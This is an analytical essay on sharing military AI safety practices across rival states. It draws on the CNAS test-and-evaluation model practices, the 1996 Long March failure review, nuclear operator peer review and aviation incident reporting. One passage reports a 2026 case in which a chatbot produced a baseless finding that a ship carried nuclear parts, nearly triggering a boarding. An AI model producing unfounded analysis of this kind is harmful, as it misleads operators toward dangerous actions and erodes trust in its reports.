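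The public can read only Part 1 of JSP 936, which the Ministry of Defence cleared for release after circulating the document internally, according to its *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024). Part 2 is the toolkit for carrying out the risk assessment. *Supporting Resources*, a page for a set of discussion cards made with the ministry's research laboratory, described Part 2 as unavailable to the general public, though this might change. Outsiders can therefore learn that a risk rating decides who approves a system, but not how officials arrive at the rating. The panel also discussed whether Britain's procedure for urgent purchases would need to change for AI, so Britain faces a version of the American waiver problem.

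### The 2024 model practices

The most developed attempt to agree on test governance across rival states came from outside government. In December 2024, American, Chinese, Indian and European experts completed 22 practices for testing military AI. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) describes nearly two years of discussion and revision in an academic track 2 dialogue. Earlier meetings had included former officials, computer scientists and lawyers, some of them from Russia. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) covers a May 2024 meeting that was probably part of the same series. The meeting took place in the same week as the first official American-Chinese talks on AI, in Geneva.

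The practices are not binding, and no government has signed them. The full text, *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* (testing, evaluation, verification and validation), leaves governments to consider whether any of them should become a legal or political commitment. The practices are lettered A to V. The table groups them by what a military would need in order to follow them, although some could reasonably go in another row.

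| What a military needs | Practices |
|---|---|
| The text alone | C: plan testing from the start of design. D: test before and after deployment, and before each move to a different environment. G: plan how results will reach commanders and civilian leaders. J: make it possible to check legal compliance. K: test the whole system as well as its parts. L: look for hazards again when conditions change, and settle how units update fielded models. P: draw on civilian standards. Q: consider a role for the United Nations. U: consider which practices to make binding. V: proceed cautiously while experience is limited. |
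| Technique that the text does not supply | A: realistic test data, with synthetic data to fill gaps. B: test methods suited to how far people can interpret the system. E: tests of rare and extreme conditions. F: validated simulation. H: tests of whether operators can supervise the system. I: limits on errors by language models. M: red teams, which attack a system to expose its weaknesses. N: checks on performance after deployment. O: data fit for their purpose. |
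| Disclosure or exchange between states | R: share lessons learned. S: set standards for investigating serious incidents. T: publish test processes and criteria. |

A rival could adopt ten of the practices from the text alone. Four of these (P, Q, U and V) mostly concern diplomats and policy staff, but the other six would change what a programme office does. Under practice D, for example, an office would have to retest the patrol drone before moving it from a desert to a coast, because a classifier trained on images of desert roads may perform poorly in sea mist. A rival could adopt that rule immediately.

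None of the 22 practices specifies who may refuse to field a system, who may waive a test or who must sign off. They also don't require a tester from outside the programme, although the CNAS summary lists independent red teaming as a general feature of AI testing. Experts from several political systems may find it easier to agree on what testers should do than on who can overrule a general. A Chinese officer who wanted to see how to assign the power to stop a deployment would learn more from Directive 3000.09, which is free online.

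The practices do have one advantage over the directive. Chinese experts helped write them, so an officer in Beijing could cite them when arguing for more testing without appearing to copy the Pentagon.

### Instructions that assume technique

Nine practices set out what a military should do but not how to do it. Practice F, for example, requires a test plan to state when testers will use simulation, how realistic it must be and how they will validate it. To validate a simulator for the patrol drone, engineers might fly the real drone past a hundred vehicles, recreate the same flights on a computer and compare the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier fails in low sun on the real flights but not on the simulated ones, the simulator is modelling glare or the camera incorrectly. Engineers need a test range, a good model of the sensor and a way to decide how closely the results must match,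 but an office that lacks these can still write in its plan that the simulator is validated.

Practice M has a similar gap. It recommends that red teams attack the logic of a system's design to find errors nobody anticipated. This works only if the team knows how to fool a classifier, and the sharing state would have good reason to withhold that training because the same skill can be used to fool an enemy's classifier. Practice I calls for error limits in language-model systems that are "negligible" and clearly specified, but lets each state set the numbers.

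Some of the missing technique is already public. The Department of Defense allows unlimited distribution of its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), so it does not treat all test methods as secret. Other parts of the technique may not exist yet. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* found that the Pentagon lacked standardised, comprehensive benchmarks for AI safety, especially for systems that adapt or perform open-ended tasks. In June 2026 the White House ordered standard test methods for national security AI within 120 days, to be published "where appropriate". A rival that adopted the nine practices would face several problems that the United States has not solved.

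### When criteria become thresholds

Practice T asks states to consider publishing the criteria they use to decide how rigorous testing should be and how severe an accident would be. It also mentions documentation standards, design policy and doctrine, legal review procedures, and the ways a military weighs AI risk against other risks. All of this is subject to national security. The proposal resembles the measure that Horowitz and Scharre discussed in 2021. How much a state would reveal depends on what it means by "criteria", which for the patrol drone could be any of the following:

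1. A severity scale that puts any accident causing a death in the top category.
2. A rule that software able to cause such an accident must undergo code analysis and in-depth safety tests.
3. A pass mark for all patrol drones, such as labelling 98% of vehicles correctly in clear air and 85% in smoke.
4. A pass mark for the K-7 drone in particular, with the ranges, speeds and weather in which it must succeed.

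The United States has already published the severity scale and the rule linking it to testing, in MIL-STD-882E. Other states could do the same without giving much away, although the scale would show a neighbour what the military cares about, such as whether it counts the death of a foreign fisherman the same as the death of a sailor.

Pass marks are different because they set performance requirements. An enemy would learn from the invented figures for patrol drones that smoke helps to hide a truck and that the military will accept a drone that mislabels about one vehicle in seven. Test conditions can also reveal doctrine. A requirement to operate for six hours without a radio link suggests that commanders expect jamming and intend to keep fighting through it. An enemy would learn even more from the K-7 figures about where to drive and in what weather.

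Pass marks are also the information a worried neighbouring state would most want. A promise of "rigorous" testing gives little idea how often a drone will attack the wrong vehicle, and managers of a late programme can call almost any test rigorous. But publishing a pass mark might not make a rival's systems safer. If the rival's engineers were aiming for 99%, a published American standard of 98% would give their managers an argument for stopping at 98%.

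As a compromise, a state could publish its rules about pass marks but keep the marks themselves secret. It could require each programme to write down its pass mark before testing begins, forbid anyone to lower it later, and record the name of any official who does. A rival could copy these rules and choose its own pass marks. The rules would stop managers from lowering the mark after a bad result, a common temptation when a project is late. The rival still would not know whether the first state's pass marks were adequate to begin with.

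Neither the United States nor Britain has published everything that practice T describes. US Directive 3000.09 assigns responsibility for risk thresholds but omits the thresholds themselves, and Britain has not released the toolkit that produces its risk ratings. So far, both governments have been much more willing to publish who decides than the standard for the decision.

### American test oversight in 2025 and 2026

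A government can easily copy a test policy, but following it takes staff, time on test ranges and a willingness to delay weapons that commanders want. The United States has recently been trying to reduce those demands. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office to shrink by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive. The stated reason was that some of its work was redundant, went beyond what the law required and slowed the delivery of weapons. Under Directive 3000.09, the office judges whether testing in realistic conditions has been good enough. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Pentagon's 2026 budget request proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds.

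The push to field military AI faster grew in 2026. In January, Hegseth told the armed forces to become "AI-first" (NOTUS, *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). In its June memorandum, the White House blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and argued that competitors had meanwhile kept fielding AI with little regard for human oversight. In the autumn, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed the adoption of drones and robots. The target for it to begin operating was October 1, 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Hegseth also moved to shorten approvals for weapons that shoot down drones. A spokesperson for the task force responsible said it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten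 U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*).

There is a reasonable case for some of this, because soldiers without a defence against drones may die while an office completes its review, and a second review that repeats the first causes delay without improving safety. The June memorandum also kept the requirement to test AI systems and called for a new AI test range. Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision of the directive as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the coming changes because the military would still want reliable weapons. Senator Ruben Gallego was less confident, and his letter to Hegseth (Gallego, 2026) asked how the Pentagon would protect its own troops and allies if the new directive left less time for testing.

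The Pentagon does not always follow the rules it has kept. Eisner (2026) reports in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that a congressional watchdog found in October 2026 that some Pentagon AI projects did not adhere closely to the department's own guidelines. Officials also sometimes misdescribe the rules. One told NOTUS that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator had always been "in the loop". The directive actually requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the weapons it sends to senior review can choose and attack a target without further human input.

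A Chinese official who followed these events could reasonably conclude that the United States considers much of its own test governance too slow. If Washington then offered the same rules to Beijing, the official might suspect an attempt to slow China down. Beijing could also refuse the offer using the White House's own argument for removing bureaucracy, that competitors are not waiting. This makes it less likely that Washington can influence how other militaries adopt AI by sharing its best practices, as Scharre, Stokes and Wallin hoped in Breaking Defense. It also makes for an awkward start for American negotiators in the official AI dialogue that the two countries agreed to launch in May 2026, according to the Center for International Security and Strategy's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026).

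The written rules would work just as well for another military whether or not the Pentagon still followed them. A Chinese programme office could, for example, require three signatures and a retest after every major software change. It might also learn from the American cuts which steps an experienced military thinks it can do without. But to know whether the Pentagon was right to make those cuts, it would need American accident figures from before and after them, which are findings rather than processes.

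Congress may limit how far the Pentagon can relax its rules. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the directive's review process into law and add criteria for testing. The bill also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomous weapons. If the bill passes, a defence secretary could no longer abolish the review by issuing a new directive, and China would have somewhat more reason to believe that the United States intends to keep the rules it recommends.

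## Independent review and the Long March rocket failures

In the Pentagon's senior review, three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before it is fielded, but all three work for the department that wants the weapon. Independent reviewers do not answer to the programme they examine.

A review board begins with a short charter that sets out the question, who appoints the members and who receives the answer. Suppose the invented patrol drone attacks an empty pickup truck on a test range and the programme blames a faulty camera. The charter might direct the board to determine whether the camera explains the attack and whether flights can resume. Members need enough expertise to recognise a bad explanation and no stake in accepting it, so retired engineers are a common choice. They also need access to the flight data, the hardware and the people who built it. They put questions to the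 programme, which must answer by a set date, and then report their conclusions and recommendations. Somebody must hold up the decision on flights until the report arrives, because otherwise the programme can ignore the board and fly the drone anyway.

### What the insurers demanded

Space insurers demanded nearly all of this from China in 1996. On February 15, a Long March 3B rocket tipped over as it left the pad at Xichang and hit a hillside 22 seconds later. The crash destroyed a nearby village and the rocket's cargo, Intelsat 708, a communications satellite built by the Californian company Space Systems/Loral. China put the death toll at six, while other estimates run to about 100. It was the third time in 38 months that a Long March carrying an American-built satellite had failed, and insurers had paid out almost $500 million on Chinese launch failures. Another satellite, Apstar-1A, was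 due to launch within months on a related rocket, the Long March 3.

*Insurance Aspects of the Long March 3B-Loral-Intelsat 708 Failure*, a chapter of the 1999 congressional inquiry known as the Cox Report, quotes at length from the insurers' and brokers' letters, which contain a fairly complete specification for a review board.

| Part of the review | Terms for China |
|---|---|
| Charter | China defines the committee's mandate before the insurers meet in Beijing in mid-April, and the insurers approve it |
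| Members | Independent and international; ideally four retired launch experts, two from Europe and two from the United States |
| Access | All information and data, with no limits on what the committee may review |
| Questions | Why the part failed, and whether the same fault could occur on the Long March 3 |
| Report | The committee may publish whatever it concludes, and the insurers read the report before the next launch |
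| Power to hold up a decision | Insurers withhold cover for Apstar-1A until China meets the terms |

Every row describes a process, and none of these processes was secret. The insurers modelled their terms on the practice of Arianespace, the French launch company, which typically set up a board within a week of a failure and received its report about two weeks later. China already had three committees investigating the crash, but the insurers complained that all three had strong links to Chinese industry.

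The committee that China appointed in April only partly met these terms. Its members were independent of Chinese industry but not of the launch business. The chairman, Wah Lim, was a senior vice president at Loral, which had to decide by May 10 whether to launch another satellite on a Chinese rocket. Other members came from Daimler-Benz Aerospace and from Hughes, the American company that had built Apstar-1A, and the rest had retired from Intelsat, British Aerospace and General Dynamics. French insurers also doubted that Loral knew enough about rockets.

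### What the committee saw, asked and recommended

The committee met Chinese engineers in Palo Alto in late April and in Beijing a week later. Kan (2003) reports in *China*, written for Congress, that four Chinese participants attended the first meeting and 22 attended the second, and that more than 100 engineers and technical staff were interviewed. China gave the members its investigation reports, explained the design of the rocket's guidance platform and showed them the workshop where staff assembled it.

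The rocket uses the platform to track which way is up. The platform sits inside a set of pivoting frames, and small motors turn the frames as the rocket moves. Chinese investigators believed that a wire to the inner frame's motor had broken and that its ends had then repeatedly touched and parted, making the rocket veer three times, but they could reproduce only the first seven or eight seconds of the 22-second flight. They had also dismissed as bad data a flat signal from a sensor on another part, the follow-up frame, when the signal should have oscillated.

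The committee asked them to explain the flat signal. It suggested that a single break, with no reconnection, was a simpler explanation, and that the break might be somewhere other than the inner frame. It recommended tests that could confirm or rule out three possible causes, including a fault in the follow-up frame. Its preliminary report also made seven general recommendations.

| Recommendation | Type |
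|---|---|
| Explain the whole flight by calculation, then by a simulation that includes real hardware | Technique |
| Study the motor and its wiring so that moving cables do not strain the solder joints | Technique, based on findings |
| Set higher standards for quality control in manufacturing and keep to them | Process |
| Re-examine the environmental tests, which might be too mild to represent a real flight | Findings |
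| Write a safety plan for the launch site and have each customer accept it | Process |
| Train staff periodically in careful handling and cleanliness | Process |
| Add redundancy so that one failed part cannot destroy the rocket | Technique |

A version limited to process would have kept three of the seven recommendations and omitted the follow-up frame. Those three are the ones a Chinese factory manager could have found in any quality manual.

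Loral had no export licence for any of this. Its technology control manager told the members that without one they could ask questions and accept or reject China's conclusions, but could not disclose non-public methods of analysis. Questions can also reveal information, which the rule did not allow for. When an experienced engineer asks why a sensor reads flat, the people answering learn where such an engineer would look first.

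The committee's secretary faxed a draft of the report to Beijing on May 7 and the final version on May 10. A Pentagon export analyst learned of it from a trade newspaper, and the US government ordered the companies to stop. The insurance broker had to collect 22 copies of the report and return them to Loral, so the insurers lost access to the review they had demanded. To get around the order, the broker's Paris manager proposed that China ask a European member to certify that the committee's report did not disagree with China's own analysis.

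### Whether the committee found the fault

Chinese engineers tested the follow-up frame from around May 20, ten days after receiving the final version, until around June 20. By early July, after dissecting components, they had traced the crash to deteriorated gold-aluminium joints in an amplifier that served the frame. In an assessment that August, the Pentagon concluded that the committee had "very likely" led China to the true cause.

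China's government disputed this in *Clumsy Distortion of the Facts*, part of its July 1999 reply to the Cox Report. It said Chinese engineers already suspected the follow-up frame in early April, decided on April 9 to simulate its failure, and spent a month preparing the test. It also said the committee had worked for only four days and had seen limited material, because China showed outsiders only results that tests had confirmed.

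The timing partly supports this account. A simulation with real hardware takes weeks to prepare, so engineers who started testing ten days after a report arrived had probably begun preparing before then. But in Beijing the Chinese team had presented a chart that ruled out every cause except the inner frame. A policy of showing only confirmed results would explain why the team said little about the follow-up frame, but not why it told the committee that this frame was not to blame.

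The best-supported view lies between these accounts. In *The Cox Committee Report* (1999), Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues at Stanford assessed the congressional inquiry's evidence. Lewis Franklin, a retired intelligence expert who wrote their chapter on missiles, thought some junior Chinese engineers would have been unhappy with the mismatch in the data. He agreed with an American interagency team that the independent review committee's report may have helped China find the cause sooner.

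### The finding about diagnostic processes

American agencies disagreed about how harmful the committee's report was. In June 1996 the CIA found no significant missile know-how in it. In March 1997 the State Department concluded that the information could significantly improve the manufacture and reliability of the rocket's guidance system. In May 1997 the Pentagon's export-control office also expected it to make ballistic missiles more reliable.

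The interagency team tried to reconcile these views in 1998. It thought the Long March 3B's guidance system was unlikely to be chosen for a future intercontinental missile. Its main technical concern was China's exposure to Western diagnostic processes, because engineers who had learned to diagnose one failure could use the same approach on any rocket or missile.

This is the strongest evidence against the idea that a state can share safety processes without strengthening a rival. Some of what the team called diagnostic process, such as knowing how to build a simulation around real hardware, would count as technique here. But the committee also showed the Chinese engineers the rule that an investigation may not close while any of the flight data contradict its explanation. That rule can be written in one line and contains no technique. Johnston and colleagues considered the example of rigorous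 fault analysis, management attention and quality control more useful to China than the information that came with it. Franklin, however, called the analysis itself straightforward engineering that Chinese engineers were probably doing too.

The Cox Report went further than the interagency team, concluding that China could adapt the guidance system for a road-mobile missile. Johnston and colleagues considered this possible but unlikely, because such a missile accelerates harder and has to survive transport by truck. They found no evidence that anything China learned from the reviews had led to the missile improvements the report described, and they criticised the report for regularly presenting worst cases as established facts. Spratt, a member of the committee that wrote the report, argued similarly in *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective* that China's rockets and missiles may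 have become more reliable, but that the committee had found nothing that increased their range, payload or accuracy.

### The Hughes reviews and the settlements

Hughes had already investigated two failures of another rocket, the Long March 2E, in December 1992 and January 1995. Both times it concluded that the fairing, the shell that protects the satellite during ascent, had given way. China denied that its rocket was at fault. After the first failure, according to Franklin, China added rivets to the fairing but did not strengthen the structure as Hughes had suggested. A launch in August 1994 succeeded, but the next Hughes satellite to fly on the rocket, in January 1995, was lost in the same way as the first.

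These reviews passed on more technique than process. According to Kan, a 1998 Pentagon assessment found that Hughes had shown Chinese engineers how to improve their coupled loads analysis, which calculates the forces a rocket and its satellite exert on each other in flight. The Pentagon thought this could contribute to China's missile capabilities but had probably not altered the strategic balance. China replied that one of its own journals had described the method in 1980 and a university textbook had covered it since.

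Hughes could analyze the failure but could not make China accept its conclusion. In July 1995 the two sides issued a joint statement that listed two possible causes, one favored by each side. The broker recalled in 1996 that the insurers had been flexible after the first failure and less so after the second, and that after the third they would not be flexible at all. China then let in outside reviewers and publicly accepted that its rocket was to blame. Johnston and colleagues describe the refusal of cover as the enforcement mechanism that brought China to a higher standard of openness. This suggests that the power to hold up a launch worked where good analysis had not, but it is only one comparison, and the 1996 committee also brought analysis.

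The American companies paid penalties for their part in the reviews. Loral settled for $20 million in January 2002 without admitting or denying the charges, agreeing to pay a $14 million fine and spend at least $6 million on export compliance. The State Department charged Hughes and Boeing, which had bought the Hughes satellite business, with 123 violations over these and other projects. The two companies accepted a $32 million penalty in early 2003. The Justice Department ended its criminal investigations without prosecuting Loral or Hughes.

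### The run of successful launches

China reported 27 successful launches in a row from October 1996 to the end of 2002. Kan notes that this raised the question of whether American help was responsible.

Luck alone is a poor explanation for the run of successes. By China's count, Long March rockets failed six times in 57 launches between 1970 and May 1999, a success rate of 89.5%. At that rate, the chance of 27 consecutive successes is 0.895^27, or about 5%. The true figure is probably lower, because the 57 launches include the start of the good run. But counting from just after the last failure will always produce a run of successes, so the calculation makes the improvement look more certain than it was.

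It is much harder to credit the reviews for the run. Hughes's advice concerned the Long March 2E, which did not fly during the run. The guidance platform fault mattered only to the three versions that shared the platform, the Long March 3A, 3B and 3C. Other versions had done well without foreign reviewers. China's reply to the Cox Report lists 20 launches of the Long March 2C between 1975 and 1998 with no failures.

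If the reviews helped the whole family of rockets, they probably did so by improving general work habits. In April 1997 China announced 44 corrective actions, which covered all the committee's recommendations. Some were repairs, such as discarding a batch of amplifiers. Others applied across the organisation: more technical exchange among the teams for different Long March rockets, stricter criteria for resuming flights after a failure, and pay linked to quality. The list was much longer than the one China had presented a year earlier, before the committee met. But three expensive failures and a threat to its foreign business would have given China reason enough to tighten quality control, and Loral maintained that none of the improvements came from the review. No public evidence shows how much of the improvement, if any, was due to the review rather than these other pressures.

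### Safety process as reliability know-how

In a rocket, an accident and a failed mission are usually the same event. The bad joint that made the rocket carrying Intelsat 708 crash beside a village could also have sent a missile off course, and engineers disciplined enough to find one bad joint will find others. A state that shares its safety process therefore faces a dilemma, because a process good enough to prevent accidents may also make the rival's weapons more reliable, even if the document describes no engineering techniques.

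One reply is that giving a rival a board's charter is very different from sitting on the board. From the 1996 terms, China would have learned to appoint outsiders, open its files to them and delay the launch until they had reported, but not to look at the follow-up frame. The agencies' published conclusions about harm concern failure modes, recommended tests and the diagnostic approach, all of which the committee supplied by working on an actual Chinese failure. If a state shared only the charter, the rival would have to find its own reviewers, and how much the board achieved would depend on their skill.

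This reply greatly reduces the leak, but it also reduces the benefit. A board of Chinese experts from outside the launch company might or might not have noticed the flat signal. The rule against closing an investigation while data remain unexplained is also short enough to include in a charter. A sharing state would then pass on the lesson that Johnston and colleagues thought most valuable, although a rival's engineers would probably already recognise it as sound practice.

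Another reply is that some safety rules work by stopping a system from being used. Suppose a rival's drones fly 1,000 patrols a year and wrongly attack ten vehicles, six of them during 200 patrols in sea mist. An independent reviewer with the power to ground the drones bans flights in mist. Wrong attacks fall to four a year and patrols to 800, so the neighbours are safer and the rival's fleet is somewhat less capable. Retraining the classifier on images of mist might prevent the same six attacks without losing any patrols, but that requires technique.

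The effect may not last. Commanders who lose a fifth of their patrols will press for a better classifier, and if the rival's engineers can build one, the ban will have led to a more capable drone. The neighbours might still be better off, since the rival would have fixed the fault before resuming flights in mist rather than after several more mistakes. A separate question is whether unreliability had kept the rival from fielding more drones.

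From the mid-1990s, American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories cooperated on protecting and accounting for nuclear material, safety work that makes the material harder to steal but does not make a warhead work better. An American interagency group approved each topic in advance, and counterintelligence staff oversaw the exchange. The laboratories held a joint demonstration and wrote a bilingual primer. Marco Di Capua, who described the programme in the Stanford assessment, judged that none of the discussions came close to helping China's weapons programme, though he worked at one of the American laboratories and so was not an independent reviewer. China halted the activities in early 1999, after the first conclusions of the Cox inquiry became public.

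### Peer review among nuclear operators

Civilian nuclear power has a much more developed system of review across political blocs. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, power companies saw that an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. In May 1989, still during the Cold War, operators from East and West met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO).

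WANO sends teams of engineers and managers from other companies to a member's plant, usually for a few weeks. They watch people at work, interview staff and compare what they see with a common set of performance objectives. Their report to the plant's managers is confidential, which makes it easier for staff to speak openly. WANO relies on pressure from other operators and on the managers' interest in avoiding an accident, because it is not a regulator and cannot shut down a reactor.

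These reviews exchange all three kinds of material. The objectives are mostly process, the visiting engineers bring technique, and the report consists of findings. Countries can be this open because nobody loses when a foreign power station runs reliably. The dilemma American officials faced over the Long March hardly arises for a reactor that only generates electricity. WANO shows that engineers from opposing blocs can examine one another's work, but it is weak evidence for sharing process alone.

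A military version would have to omit the visits. Two countries could agree on objectives for a review board, and each could have its own inspectors check its programmes against them. Each year they might also tell each other how many reviews took place and how many delayed a fielding decision, which would reveal nothing about any weapon. However, neither side could verify the other's figures, and a board that never delayed a decision might be very good at preventing problems or too afraid of its generals to delay one.

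### What American law allows

American law makes a distinction similar to the one between a charter and a review. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations control "defense services" as well as weapons and technical data. These services include helping foreign persons design, develop, test, repair or use items on the US Munitions List, which covers military drones and missiles. Training counts as help, whether it takes place in the United States or abroad. Anyone providing such a service needs approval, and the department's policy is to refuse it for China.

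The regulations exclude public-domain information from controlled technical data. Public-domain information includes material anyone can get from bookshops, libraries or open conferences, and documents the government has cleared for unlimited release. An American can therefore send a Chinese officer a copy of MIL-STD-882E or Directive 3000.09.

However, the exclusion covers the document but not necessarily a conversation about it. State Department officials explained during the Long March inquiry that giving a foreigner an encyclopaedia article needs no licence, but an experienced engineer who provides the same article during a technical discussion may be performing a defense service, because the engineer's judgement shapes how the foreigner uses it. Loral's briefing had wrongly told the committee that it could discuss anything already public. An American consultant who helped a Chinese programme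 office apply a published hazard-log format to its own drone would probably face the same problem, even if they shared only published information.

Congress tightened the rules on failure reviews while the Cox inquiry was still under way. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 1999 returned satellite export licensing to the State Department and required a licence before any American company took part in a foreign launch-failure investigation. It also made the Pentagon monitor such work at the company's expense. Johnston and colleagues complained that officials were applying the new rules to allies and university researchers as well as to China. Congress loosened the controls on many commercial satellites in 2013 but kept the restrictions on China.

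A separate law, section 1201 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2000, restricts the American military's own contact with China's armed forces. It bars the defence secretary from authorising contact that would create a national security risk through "inappropriate exposure" to any of twelve subjects. These include nuclear operations, surveillance and reconnaissance, advanced combined-arms operations, experiments related to new forms of warfare, transfers of military technology, and access to Pentagon laboratories. Search-and-rescue and humanitarian operations are exempt.

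The law does not ban safety talks, and it leaves the Pentagon to judge what exposure is inappropriate. Officers could probably explain a published test policy to their Chinese counterparts, since anyone can already read it. A tour of the range where testers apply that policy to a reconnaissance drone would be much harder to justify. Difficulty may also arise when a Chinese officer who has read the policy asks how the Americans would apply it to a particular Chinese drone. A useful answer would draw on American experience with similar weapons, and the law gives officers good reason not to provide it.

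## Incident reporting and accident investigation

Independent reviewers can only examine failures that someone reports to them. A military may learn of a failure through a near-miss report, in which someone inside the organisation describes an event that nearly caused an accident, or through a formal investigation after an accident. A state may also warn a foreign government that a system has malfunctioned, so that the government does not mistake this for an attack. Proposals for cooperation often call all of these "incident reporting", although they have different purposes, readers and deadlines and reveal different information.

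An episode from the spring of 2026 shows how incident reporting differs from accident investigation. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), which retells a CNN report, describes how American special operations analysts used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. According to the chatbot's analysis, the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the analysis and found it baseless. The military called off the boarding, so there was no accident to investigate, but a near-miss report could have recorded what went wrong with the chatbot. If the analyst had noticed the mistake an hour later, Washington would also have needed a fast way to tell Beijing that the boarding was an error.

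### Near-miss reports and NASA's role

The best-known system for near-miss reports is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. It grew out of a crash on December 1, 1974, when a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the ground. United told its own pilots about the danger, but there was no arrangement for warning other airlines.

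The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a national reporting programme in 1975. Pilots and air traffic controllers were reluctant to report their mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA paid NASA to receive the reports instead. NASA knew aviation well and had no power to punish anyone who worked in it. The new system opened in April 1976.

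Pilots, controllers, mechanics, cabin crew, dispatchers and drone operators can all file a report. The reporter's name and contact details go on a detachable strip of the form. Analysts read the report, look for urgent hazards and sometimes phone the reporter with questions. NASA then stamps the strip with the date and sends it back, so the reporter has the only proof of filing. Analysts remove the names of people and companies, reduce the date to a month and the time to a six-hour band, and generalise anything else that might identify someone.

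The reporter gets two kinds of protection. An FAA regulation bars the agency from using the report as evidence against the person who filed it. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record it, but it will waive the fine or suspension when the reporter meets these conditions:

- The reporter filed within ten days of the event, or of learning about it.
- The violation was inadvertent.
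- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the reporter in violation during the previous five years.

Reports of crimes and accidents get no anonymity, and NASA passes them to the authorities with the names attached.

NASA publishes many of the remaining reports in a searchable database and a monthly newsletter, and it alerts the FAA and manufacturers to urgent hazards. It has received more than two million reports. It warns users not to calculate accident rates from the reports, because reporting is voluntary and nobody knows how many events go unreported.

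Nearly all of this is process, and a rival could copy the form, the ten-day deadline, the conditions for protection and the separable strip without learning anything about an aircraft. Finding a body to play NASA's role would be harder. An armed force might use a university or a research institute, but its staff would need enough technical knowledge to understand the reports and enough independence to refuse a general who asked for a reporter's name. The US Air Force runs a similar programme for its own aircrew, so the idea can work inside a military, at least where members trust the promise of protection.

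However, NASA's choice of what to remove from a report is poorly suited to military use. Suppose the operator of the hypothetical patrol drone cancels an attack on a civilian truck with one second left and files a report. The table shows NASA's approach applied to that report.

| Detail in the report | Under NASA's approach | What an enemy could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's name | Removed | Whom to approach or blackmail |
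| Operator's unit | Removed, as an airline's name would be | Where the military has deployed the drone |
| Date and time | Month and six-hour band only | Roughly when patrols fly |
| Type of drone | Kept | Which weapon has the fault |
| The label changed to "military" when the truck drove into low sun | Kept | How to trigger the fault |
| The operator cancelled after nineteen seconds | Kept | How slowly operators react |

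NASA protects the reporter but publishes the fault so that other pilots know about it. A military would have to keep the fault secret too, which leaves almost nothing to share with a rival. Even the total number of reports can reveal something about operations. If a navy reports forty near misses in a strait one month and five the next, a neighbour can guess that it has cut its patrols or grounded part of its fleet. Two states could more safely share the percentage of near-miss reports that led to a change in design or training, which would give some idea whether anyone acts on the reports.

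### Annex 13 and the military exclusion

Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation is the global standard for formal investigation of aircraft accidents. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, first adopted it in 1951. Under the annex, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents, and investigators should not apportion blame or liability.

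The country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation. It must notify the countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft, and each of them may send an accredited representative with technical advisers. These representatives can examine the wreckage, hear what witnesses said, attend the reading of the flight recorders and comment on the draft report. For larger aircraft, the investigating country sends a preliminary report to the other countries involved and to ICAO within 30 days. It should publish the final report within twelve months if possible. If the report is late, it should issue a statement on each anniversary of the crash.

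ICAO's Annex 13 covers the duties, rights and deadlines in an accident investigation, while a separate multi-volume manual explains techniques such as examining wreckage. A state could therefore share the annex as a model for military investigations without giving its rival any advice on how to analyse a failed classifier.

Annex 13 does not apply to military aircraft, because Article 3 of the convention excludes "state aircraft", which include any used by military, customs or police services. If the patrol drone crashes into a neighbour's fishing village, the convention does not require the drone's owner to investigate, notify the neighbour or admit foreign representatives.

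A military failure comes under Annex 13 when it harms a civil aircraft. In January 2020 an Iranian air defence unit shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing 176 people. Iran's civil investigators reported that the unit had misaligned its launcher by more than 100 degrees after moving it, which made a departing airliner look like an incoming threat. Canada had lost 55 citizens, and its transportation safety board complained that the final report did not explain the underlying reasons the unit fired. Iran had disclosed a specific technical error, but families and foreign governments also wanted to know who had authority to shoot and why the unit's checks had failed. A military may be as unwilling to answer these questions about process as it is to answer questions about technique.

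Armed forces investigate their own accidents under national rules. The US Air Force generally holds two inquiries into a serious crash. A safety board promises witnesses confidentiality and uses what they say only to prevent another accident. A separate board then collects its own evidence for legal purposes and for the public. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled that the Air Force could withhold confidential statements to safety investigators from people who request government records. Another country could adopt this two-board system without seeing any of the Air Force's reports.

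The United States also publishes some findings about drones. Air Force reports on lost Reapers, for example, have described failures of the starter-generator, which supplies the aircraft's electrical power. An enemy gains little from knowing this, because it has no way to make a generator wear out sooner. But knowing about a classifier error is useful to an enemy that can reproduce the conditions that cause it. The intelligence value of a published finding therefore depends heavily on whether an outsider can trigger the fault.

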